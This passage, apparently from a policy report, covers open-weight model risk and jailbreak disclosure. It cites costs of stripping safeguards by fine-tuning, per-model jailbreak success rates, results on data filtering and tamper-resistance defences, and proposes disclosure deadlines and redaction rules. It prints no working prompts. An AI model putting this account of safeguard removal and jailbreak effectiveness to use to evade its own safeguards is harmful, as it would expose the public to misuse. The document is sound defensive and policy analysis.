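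This procedure comes closer to what Anthropic asked for, since it rests on a published law and a company can challenge the result. It is also likely slower than a letter that takes effect the same evening, and it applies only to the EU market. In an emergency, the Commission would probably need the developer to act voluntarily while the Commission gathered evidence.

The UK has no comparable power designed for general-purpose models. AISI tests them by agreement with developers and cannot order a company to change or withdraw one. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before Parliament in July, covers the security of essential services and their suppliers, not the release of AI models. British ministers would therefore have to persuade the developer or ask the US government for help. The June order showed how weak that position can be when it barred foreign users, including AISI,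 from the models AISI had helped to test.

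## Models whose weights are public

The US government could force Fable 5 offline because every copy ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Nobody could do the same with Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. For a model like this, most containment has to happen before release. Afterwards, people can only make misuse harder and limit the damage.

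### Why nobody can recall a published model

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In 2025, outsiders found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

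An open-weight model loses most of the safeguards of a hosted one. Anyone running a copy can leave out the safety classifier and undo the safety training, and the developer can't ban their account or search records of their use. The developer can release a corrected version, but anyone who wants to exploit the weakness can keep using the old one.

In 2023, Meta failed to contain a leak of LLaMA, a language model it meant to share only with approved researchers. It announced the model on 24 February, and about a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta got the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a tool for downloading them, but copies kept circulating over file-sharing networks, and within weeks hobbyists were running a version on laptops. LLaMA was weak by today's standards. If a thief leaked one of today's strongest hosted models, the leak would release abilities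 that the developer had judged safe only behind classifiers and account controls.

### What it costs to remove the safeguards

A user can remove a model's refusals by training it further or editing its weights directly. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment that cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1 percent for less than $200, using one graphics card. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes a more recent experiment in which researchers removed the protections from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, with $500 of retraining.

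Many attackers don't even need to do this, because they can download a copy that somebody else has altered. Hadley, who runs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, tested two such copies with requests for help with terrorism. One complied with 89 percent of the requests and the other with all of them. But his test also included 25 models with their safeguards intact, and about a third of all the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would find, so some models need little unlocking.

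Tampering can damage a model's other abilities, which would make it less useful to an attacker. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. It counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a general knowledge test. Even within this limit, every model could reach a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the limit, some models scored as more harmful but had become too weak to be much practical help.

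Those 21 models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply fully to the largest models. Hadley notes that removal gets harder as models grow and that nobody outside Moonshot AI knows how well Kimi K3 would resist it. The Kimi K2.5 experiment suggests that size alone doesn't make removal expensive.

### One jailbreak on seven open-weight models

People who can't retrain a model can still use a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper's retests, described earlier for hosted models, also covered seven models with public weights. The table shows how many of his 179 harmful requests each of the seven answered fully when he used the jailbreak.

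| Developer | Model | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-0528 | Not tested | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | No reasoning mode |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 13.4% | 0% |

DeepSeek's models made no real progress from one generation to the next. Moonshot AI's improved a lot, and reasoning helped both of its models. When Kimi K3 reasoned before answering, it explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in its reasoning in at least 86 percent of cases.

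The developer of a hosted model could switch reasoning on automatically for suspicious requests, but users of an open-weight model choose the setting themselves, so the figures without reasoning are the better guide to the risk. With reasoning off, Kimi K3 answered about one request in five.

Results from Meta's models suggest that the outer layers matter a lot. Llama 4 Maverick answered nearly every request, while Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's newer hosted model, blocked most of the same requests before answering. Better safety training in the newer model may explain part of the difference.

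### When a technique moves from a closed model to an open one

A technique discovered on a closed model may do the most damage on an open model with the same weakness. Anyone with a copy of the open model can keep using the technique indefinitely, even after the closed model's developer has blocked it.

The open model's capabilities limit this danger. AISI, the US testing centre CAISI and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* have all compared open models with closed ones. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, from June 2026, with particular closed models, and the gaps in its row are the times between GLM-5.2's release and theirs.

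| Source | Ability measured | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Cyberattacks | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, so by its tests open models are catching up. The true gap may be wider than the one in the table. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. But people often run private tests through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions of open models and make them look worse than they are.

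If open models stay around six months behind closed ones, people will be able to download models with the hacking abilities of December 2026's best closed models by about the middle of 2027. A developer that contains a jailbreak of its hosted model can hold back those abilities until then, but probably not much longer. Defenders can best use the delay to prepare for these abilities becoming publicly available.

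### What people can still do after release

Companies that host open models can add their own classifiers. This matters most for the largest models, which most people will use through a host because they can't run them at home. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, dozens of times the memory of an ordinary computer. Anzen Research compared Moonshot AI's own filtered service with an outside host that had no filter, and found that some of the apparent refusals came from the service rather than the model. However, users can avoid a host's filters by choosing another host.

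Hadley wants hosting companies to check customers who run stripped models at scale. He also warns that somebody could host a stripped version of a leading model in a country with lax rules and let anyone with an account use it. Size is only a temporary barrier to running a capable model at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models' performance within a year.

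Model-sharing sites can remove altered copies. People have retrained thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards, and Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find the ones that break their rules. Both stripped models in Hadley's test were available on mainstream sites at the time. Researchers have developed tests that compare two sets of weights to determine whether one model derives from the other, which could help a site find renamed copies of a banned model. Removal keeps out casual users, but determined ones will find a copy elsewhere, as the LLaMA leak showed.

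The developer can also fix the next version, as Moonshot AI may have done between Kimi K2.5 and K3. Copies of the old model remain unfixed, but they matter less as hosts and users move to newer ones. An attacker who wants the latest abilities then has to get past the latest safeguards. For an attacker willing to retrain the model, though, better refusals may add only a few hundred dollars to the cost.

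People who discover a technique that works on a model with public weights can keep it secret for longer. An embargo normally ends when the developer has a fix, but published weights will never get one, so the embargo has no natural end date. The technique still won't stay secret forever, because somebody else may find it or leak it.

The value of keeping a technique secret depends on what it does. A prompt that only gets past an open model's refusals gives a skilled attacker little, because they can cheaply retrain the model to remove the refusals. Keeping the prompt secret mainly protects against unskilled users and gives hosting companies time to block it, so the finder should warn the larger hosts as well as the developer. Secrecy matters more for a technique that makes the model more capable, such as a much better scaffold, because an attacker can't get the same result just by removing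 refusals.

Finally, defenders can harden the targets, the only one of these measures that works against someone who already has a stripped copy. For software, this means using the months before open models catch up to find and patch flaws. But the patches have to reach users quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in their code but not yet sent them to users. Software projects that work in public therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a security fix and shipping it.

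For biology, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works whichever model the customer used. In 2025 a Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed the DNA encoding them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Screening protects much less if a buyer can go to a company that doesn't do it.

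### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The most promising protection before release is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. Ordinary safety training mostly changes whether a model will use what it has learned, so a little more training can reverse it. If the model never learned the material, an attacker would have to teach it from scratch.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from the beginning, some on filtered data. Their filter has two stages:

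1. A program searches every document for terms on a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 specialised biology papers. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92 percent of the main training data.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that seem to contain dangerous knowledge, while keeping harmless biology.

The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed everything the first stage caught. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

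The team measured the effect with multiple-choice biology questions, a harmless stand-in for knowledge of weapons. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered model, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as earlier methods had withstood. Ordinary retraining on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid another defence they tested.

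However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the questions. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts how a model processes harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

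O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right text may not need the model. This is true of simple facts, but a strong model might still save the attacker a lot of work by explaining several difficult papers and combining their contents. The experiment used short passages and small models, so it can't rule this out.

Overcoming the resistance also takes less time and money than "10,000 steps" might suggest. The retraining attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and Casper and colleagues estimate that attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Having to collect the right training data might still stop an attacker, but nobody knows how hard that would be in practice.

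OpenAI had less success with filtering. It reused an existing filter for gpt-oss, which roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources. When researchers compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model whose data had not had the same reduction, they found no clear difference in biology. Half of a very large amount of text may still be enough to learn from, so this is consistent with O'Brien's results. It suggests that a developer has to remove nearly all of the dangerous material.

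Filtering is better suited to biology than to hacking. A model without detailed knowledge of virology can still be useful to most people. But the knowledge needed to attack software is much the same as the knowledge needed to repair it, so filtering it out would probably also make the model worse at repairing software.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also train the finished model so that later changes can't easily bring back harmful behaviour. Some simulate an attacker's retraining during this training, and others try to disrupt the parts of the model that handle harmful requests.

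Defences meant to withstand retraining have performed poorly. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report that their defences withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, even the best fail after several hundred training steps. One reason is that inventors tend to train and test against a narrow range of attacks, while an attacker can try many and keep whichever works. Methods that resist retraining better often damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

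Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested five specially defended versions of Meta's Llama 3, and at least one attack succeeded on each. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. A developer can add defensive training as an extra obstacle for casual users, but shouldn't publish a model that would be dangerous without it.

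### Attacking the model before publishing it

Since attackers will probably remove a model's safeguards, the developer needs to know how dangerous the model is without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate of this danger for gpt-oss, made before OpenAI released the model. The estimate assumes an attacker who has expert staff and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

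First they trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without harming its abilities. They then trained it to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, with a web browser to help, and at hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions that the company wanted to answer:

- Could an attacker bring the model up to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI thinks a model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm?
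- Would releasing it add much to what people could already do with other open models?

OpenAI answered no to both. In biology, the retrained model did slightly better than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. On outside tests by SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss.

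The comparison may overstate what gpt-oss added, since OpenAI retrained only its own model and the others might also have improved with retraining. On the other hand, the test covers only the methods available in 2025, and people can keep improving a published model with better tools for years. OpenAI also judged its own release, although outsiders helped with the testing.

The same test might well turn out differently today. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 is about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out four months after gpt-oss, and that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models used for comparison. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had published such a test before release. Hadley writes that he knows of no major open release with a published test of whether its guardrails can withstand attempts to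 remove them. He overlooks the gpt-oss study, which included one, but he is right that such tests should be standard.

### A hosted-only period before release

A developer can also offer a model only through its own servers at first and publish the weights later. Until then, it can watch how people use the model, let outsiders test it, and still withdraw it. It can offer a fine-tuning service to see what people try to turn the model into.

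Moonshot AI did something like this with Kimi K3, though apparently not for safety reasons. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* announced the hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, saying the company was working out technical details with hosting partners. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) confirms that the weights came out on the 27th, 11 days after the hosted model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) gives the launch date as 17 July, but the company and the government testers both give the 16th.

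Four days before that period ended, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the public an independent view of the model. Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but it never managed to run its own code on the target, which the best closed models did in about half of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

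Moonshot AI published the weights on schedule. The results may not have justified a delay, since the model was well behind the closed models, but there is no public sign that any result would have led to one. A hosted-only period does little for safety unless the developer decides beforehand which findings would make it postpone or cancel the release.

Eleven days is also too short to fix much. If testers find a jailbreak during the hosted period, the developer can block it with a classifier, but that classifier doesn't protect copies of the weights. Only changes to the model itself will carry over, and those take weeks. The developer therefore needs enough time to find problems, retrain the model and retest it with the classifiers switched off.

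Commercial pressure discourages a longer wait. Krywko reports that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers it couldn't. Governments aren't pushing for delay either. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly left out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

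### The case for publishing weights

Much of the research in this section would have been impossible without open weights. Outsiders who can only send a model prompts can't test how it resists retraining or look inside it for the cause of a weakness. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 as a release that let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the leading ones. Hospitals and governments can also run an open model on their own computers without sending private data to anyone.

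Open models have no single point of control, which makes containment harder but also makes it harder to cut off people who depend on them. Defenders lost Fable 5 overnight in June, but nobody can take GLM-5.2 away from them in the same way. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web quotes a reply from Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast.

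Supporters of open weights also argue, as some do about grading jailbreaks, that only the risk added beyond existing alternatives should count. The argument is stronger for open weights, because models that people have already downloaded will always be available. Wallace and colleagues gave added risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company would have few ways to intervene later.

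The difficulty is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each add 5 percent to what attackers can do, every developer can truthfully say that its model added little, but the total has risen by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). OpenAI also asked whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to a fixed level of danger, which guards against this problem. A developer that sets such a limit, and tests whether a version of each model without safeguards exceeds it, will eventually have to stop publishing weights even if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

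## Deciding what to publish and when

Someone eventually has to decide how much to tell the public about a technique, whether or not the developer manages to block it. Publishing too much gives attackers a working method, but users who are told too little can't judge which models they can rely on, and a slow developer has less reason to act. Several options exist between saying nothing and publishing the full method.

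### Levels of openness

| What the public learns | What defenders gain | What an attacker could rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Time, if somebody is working on a fix | Nothing |
| That a flaw exists in a named model, and when more details will follow | Users can take precautions, and the developer has a public date to meet | Nothing directly, but a search looks more worthwhile |
| Success rates by model and area of harm | Customers can compare models and see which developers have improved | Nothing, but the attacker learns which model to try first |
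| The general class of technique | Other developers and researchers can test for the same weakness | A similar method, given some skill and time |
| Examples with parts removed | Researchers can study why the method works and check the finder's claims | Often most of the method |
| The full method | Anyone can repeat the test on any model and train defences against it | Everything |

How much an attacker gains at each level of disclosure depends on the model. Grok 4.5 was so easy to break in FAR.AI's tests that an attacker would learn almost nothing from hearing that someone has jailbroken it. Fable 5 resisted every combination FAR.AI tried, so the same announcement about it would give an attacker new information, and naming the class of technique would narrow the search a lot.

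Software researchers have usually thought it safe to say that a flaw exists. In July 2025 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began announcing each report within about a week of sending it. Willis (2025) explained that the team would name the vendor, the product and the deadline but share nothing that would materially help anyone find the flaw. It is now harder to guarantee that an announcement won't help. In October 2026 Chainguard found the PHP flaw the night it heard that something was coming, so a finder should keep even this kind of announcement broad.

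Publishing an example with parts removed is still risky because a strong AI model may be able to fill in the gaps. The finder can check the redaction by giving the redacted version, along with an AI model running on an isolated machine, to a skilled tester who has never seen the original. If the tester can rebuild a working method within a day, the redaction has failed.

Nobody should publish the harmful answers at any level, since blocking the prompt doesn't make them any less dangerous.

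### The deadlines that software settled on

CERT/CC (2000) announced that, from 9 October 2000, it would disclose every flaw it received 45 days after the first report, even if no patch existed. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC continued to withhold exploits, so the deadline applied to a description of the flaw, not a working attack. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline, with exceptions for active exploitation, especially serious or trivial threats, and fixes that require changing an established standard. CERT/CC published its notice about ChatGPT-4o, described earlier, on the 45th day.

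Project Zero adopted its 90-day disclosure deadline after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when to publish, according to its policy FAQ (Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025). Under the earlier approach, many fixes took over six months and some never came. Under the deadline, vendors fixed 95.5 percent of 2,131 flaws in time. The team made exceptions in only ten cases, including Spectre and Meltdown.

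These figures are good evidence that deadlines work, but they come from a Google team. The FAQ acknowledges that some vendors prioritize Project Zero's reports over other people's. An independent researcher who gives an AI company 90 days may not get the same attention.

From 2021, Project Zero also gave users time to install each patch. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a vendor fixed a flaw within 90 days, the team waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the details. A fix on day 47 meant publication on day 77. When attackers were already using a flaw, the vendor had seven days to fix it instead of 90.

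### Shorter deadlines in response to AI

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero stopped withholding the details of a flaw for an extra 30 days after a fix. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives two main reasons. AI has made it more likely that several people, including criminals, will find the same flaw. It also lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details after a fix only creates "a false sense of secrecy".

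The team now publishes a fixed number of days after its report, whatever the vendor has done. That number will fall twice:

| Vendor's fix | Old rule (90+30) | Since 13 November 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 3 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |
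| None | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

For now, a vendor that fixes a flaw within 60 days gets more secrecy than before. The pressure on vendors comes later. They had told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while companies were still improving their processes, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible.

Open-source maintainers may not be able to fix flaws as fast as they are reported. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had used its models to find and report 5,087 flaws in open-source software, and knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12 percent. Many of the reports may have been too recent to have been patched, but if maintainers cannot keep up, shorter disclosure deadlines will make more unfixed flaws public.

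Anthropic aims to share details of flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise, or after a patch. But a deadline puts little pressure on anyone if the finder doesn't enforce it. VulnCheck, which found a 90-day window stated in the same policy, complained that ten findings had passed that deadline without being published.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline. The company normally waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but reserves the right to publish without it if the vendor doesn't respond or hasn't acted with appropriate diligence. This rule is reasonable, and OpenAI could offer the same terms to people who report jailbreaks to it. Its non-disclosure agreement gives them no such right.

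### Does a deadline suit a flaw that may never be fully fixed?

People who set disclosure deadlines for software flaws assume that the vendor can fully fix the flaw. The developer of a hosted model may only cut a jailbreak's success rate, say from 80 percent to 1 percent, and the finder and developer can then argue indefinitely over whether that counts as a fix. Project Zero had similar arguments with software vendors, often exchanging several messages about a single flaw. Under the new policy, it will still report whether a flaw is fixed, but this no longer affects the disclosure date. The finder of a jailbreak can likewise publish the remaining success rate on a set date and let readers judge it.

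The deadline for a severe jailbreak should apply to information about the risk, such as which models are vulnerable and how badly. The full method should not be published until a block has held up in testing. Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws on the grounds that each one is usually a single link in a longer attack, which leaves an attacker with a lot of work to do, but that defense may not apply to a universal jailbreak, which may need no further work.

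Project Zero also publishes when a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, because it then treats the report as an ordinary bug, which people are free to discuss. This reasoning only partly applies to companies that exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. A company that insists a jailbreak isn't a security flaw has little reason to object when people discuss one, but the people at risk from a weapon or a cyberattack had no part in that decision. The company's refusal therefore justifies publishing its name and its model's results, but not the prompt.

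A 45-day deadline is demanding but realistic for hosted models, because Anthropic has needed from two to several weeks to retrain a classifier and users don't have to install anything. If the total risk of exposure is 1 percent a day, as in the earlier example with ten informed organisations, the technique has a 64 percent chance of staying private for 45 days and a 41 percent chance of staying private for 90.

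### When the clock starts

When only one vendor is involved, the publication deadline can be counted from the day the finder sends the report. It shouldn't be counted from the vendor's reply, because the vendor could then delay publication by not answering. CERT/CC counts from its first attempt to contact the vendor, unless it has negotiated another date with the reporter.

When a technique affects several developers, a single disclosure deadline is unfair to any company notified late, as X was in CERT/CC's case involving seven companies. Separate deadlines would be fairer but would delay publication, and each newly discovered vulnerable model would delay it again. If a finder identified another affected company every two weeks, a 45-day embargo might never end.

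A workable compromise is to set one publication date, counted from the first attempt to notify any developer, and guarantee developers notified later a minimum of perhaps 14 days. The parties can agree at the outset to cap extensions at 30 days in total. A new model should not restart the countdown for a company that already knows about the technique, because the company could have tested the model before releasing it.

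### What finders have chosen

In 2023 a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, found that a simple prompt could make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data, some of it personal. They extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200. They discovered the flaw on 11 July, told OpenAI on 30 August and published the full method 90 days later, on 28 November.

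Full publication was defensible because the flaw leaked private text rather than helping anyone build a weapon, and because other researchers could use the method to check their own models. The group warned, however, that blocking a particular prompt does not fix the underlying weakness, which is that models memorise some of their training data. ChatGPT later began to refuse such prompts, but in January 2024 researchers at Dropbox reported that variations still worked, and OpenAI had to extend its block.

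Barton-Cooper had planned to release the code for his safety project, including a prompt that turned out to be easy to convert into a universal jailbreak. He now advises that before researchers publish a tool that makes models misbehave, they ask how many changes would turn it into a jailbreak.

He published his account at least ten months after he first contacted developers. It gave success rates for every model and named the general kinds of technique involved, but not how he combined them. He also reported the effect of removing each of the prompt's six components, identifying the components only by number. Removing one cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, while removing another made no difference on any model. Readers can see that the prompt depends on particular components, which developers can identify from the private version.

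He said he published this much because every technique was already public, the results would help developers and inform everyone else, the prompt itself would stay private, and he had tried to warn the affected companies first. He was still unsure about publishing the results for each model, since they could direct attackers to the easiest targets. That risk is real but probably small, because attackers can easily find the weakest models themselves. The results also showed customers and officials how much the models differed, which they had few other ways to learn.

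On 24 July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, who normally publishes jailbreaks, claimed to have a technique that worked on all the leading models but declined to release it. Pliny was worried about causing more bans on models, six weeks after the US order against Fable 5. No independent tester has publicly confirmed the claim, and no developer has publicly described a fix. The claim is plausible, since AISI had recently found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, but Anthropic had disputed Pliny's previous claim about Fable 5.

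Withholding the prompt was safer for the public, but an unverified announcement is a poor substitute for a report because it gives users nothing to act on and helps developers only if they also receive the method privately.

A finder who wants credit for a jailbreak without publishing it can use a method that Anthropic applies to software flaws. Anthropic records a hash of each finding's details in a public ledger. When it later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they haven't changed. A jailbreaker could do the same with a prompt, adding a long random string before hashing so that nobody can find the text by guessing. The hash would prove that the finder had the prompt when the hash was recorded, but an independent tester would still have to check that the prompt worked.

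### The arguments for publishing and for waiting

Project Zero's experience suggests that publicity makes slow companies act. Without it, developers may leave flaws unfixed, as when some released new models that Barton-Cooper's year-old prompt could still break. Users can't repair a hosted model, but publicity also lets them protect themselves. A hospital can choose a model that resists attack, and a company can stop using a vulnerable one for sensitive work.

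Delaying publication helps protect users only if the developer uses the time to work on a fix. Suppose a company that ignores private reports would take 300 days to fix a jailbreak, and the total risk of exposure is 1 percent a day. The technique has a 95 percent chance of getting out before the fix. If a public warning that didn't reveal the method doubled the daily risk but led to a fix within 60 days, the chance would fall to 70 percent. In general, a warning is worthwhile if it shortens the wait by a larger factor than it raises the daily risk. When a developer is already close to a fix, a warning can't shorten the wait much, so staying quiet is better.

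CERT/CC makes a similar distinction. It may publish earlier than planned if, for example, there is evidence of active exploitation, or the vendor doesn't respond, acts in bad faith or denies that the flaw exists.

Naming the vulnerable model and the jailbreak's success rate creates most of the pressure on the company to fix it, and tells customers what they need to know. Publishing the prompt as well adds more pressure, but it endangers everyone an attacker might harm. The strongest reason to release the full method is that other researchers can then check the result and build on it. For a severe jailbreak, a few trusted testers can do much of that privately.

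### Redaction and the H5N1 papers

In 2011, biologists tried to publish a dangerous result without its method, but gave up within months. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

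In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions of flu experiments but leave out the details that would let someone repeat them. US officials were to find a way to share those details with people who had a legitimate need for them. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments while the debate continued.

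Officials never found a practical way to share the details with only some people. Public health laboratories in many countries wanted the details to help them recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Someone would have had to decide who qualified for access and trust all of them to keep the information private. Export controls and freedom-of-information law made a restricted system harder still. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that it would be better to delay the papers and then publish them in full.

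The advisory board reversed its position in March, after reading revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets that caught it through the air than many people had feared, and the board had heard more about the benefits for monitoring wild viruses. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

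Redaction failed in the H5N1 case largely because so many people needed the redacted details. It should work better for a jailbreak of hosted models, since only the affected developers and a few government testers need the full prompt. Barton-Cooper could handle requests for his unredacted version with an online form. A technique that works on public weights is closer to the H5N1 case, because every company that hosts the model has a reason to ask for the full version.

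A finder should decide what to withhold and who may have it before giving a talk or posting a summary. Fouchier described his work at a conference in September 2011, months before the board recommended withholding any details. When the board made that recommendation, no system existed for sharing the withheld details.

### A procedure for deciding

Silvanovich argues against using severity to set a deadline, because a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. That is a good reason to base the date mainly on the risk of rediscovery. Severity still matters for deciding how much detail to release, since it determines how much harm the details could do. The finder and the developers, or a coordinator acting for them, can work through these steps:

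1. Check whether the technique is already in use or in public. If it is, warn users immediately and tell them how to protect themselves, but don't repeat the method.
2. Set a date. For a hosted model, start with 45 days from the first attempted contact. Shorten this to 30 or less if the finder needed only a few hours or used public techniques, because other people will probably find the same weakness soon.
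3. Grade the severity as if the method were public. A minor jailbreak can appear in full on the chosen date, whether or not anyone has fixed it.
4. For a severe one, ask what each developer has done. If the fix has passed its tests everywhere, publish the results and the general class. If a developer needs a little longer and can show progress, extend the date once.
5. Try the technique on widely used models with public weights. If it gives attackers something that they couldn't get by cheaply removing the model's refusals, keep both the method and its class private, since no fix will reach existing copies.
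6. Before releasing any redacted example, have an outsider try to rebuild the method from it.

The table shows how much to publish on the chosen date, and what can follow.

| Finding | On the date | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The full method | Nothing more to release |
| Severe, blocked on every affected hosted model | Results by model and the general class | Redacted examples that pass the rebuilding test |
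| Severe, with one developer still vulnerable | The name of the vulnerable model and its success rate | The general class, once that developer has a working block |
| Severe, and gives attackers something new on public weights | That a flaw exists, and which models it affects | More detail only when better public models make the technique irrelevant |

The table leaves out the full method for a severe jailbreak. A finder could release it once the technique and its variants fail on every model that can still do serious harm, but old prompts often work again in new combinations, as Barton-Cooper's did. A prompt that unlocks help with biological or chemical weapons should stay private indefinitely. If it unlocks help with cyberattacks, the finder can reconsider after about a year, because freely available tools may by then do everything the jailbreak unlocked.
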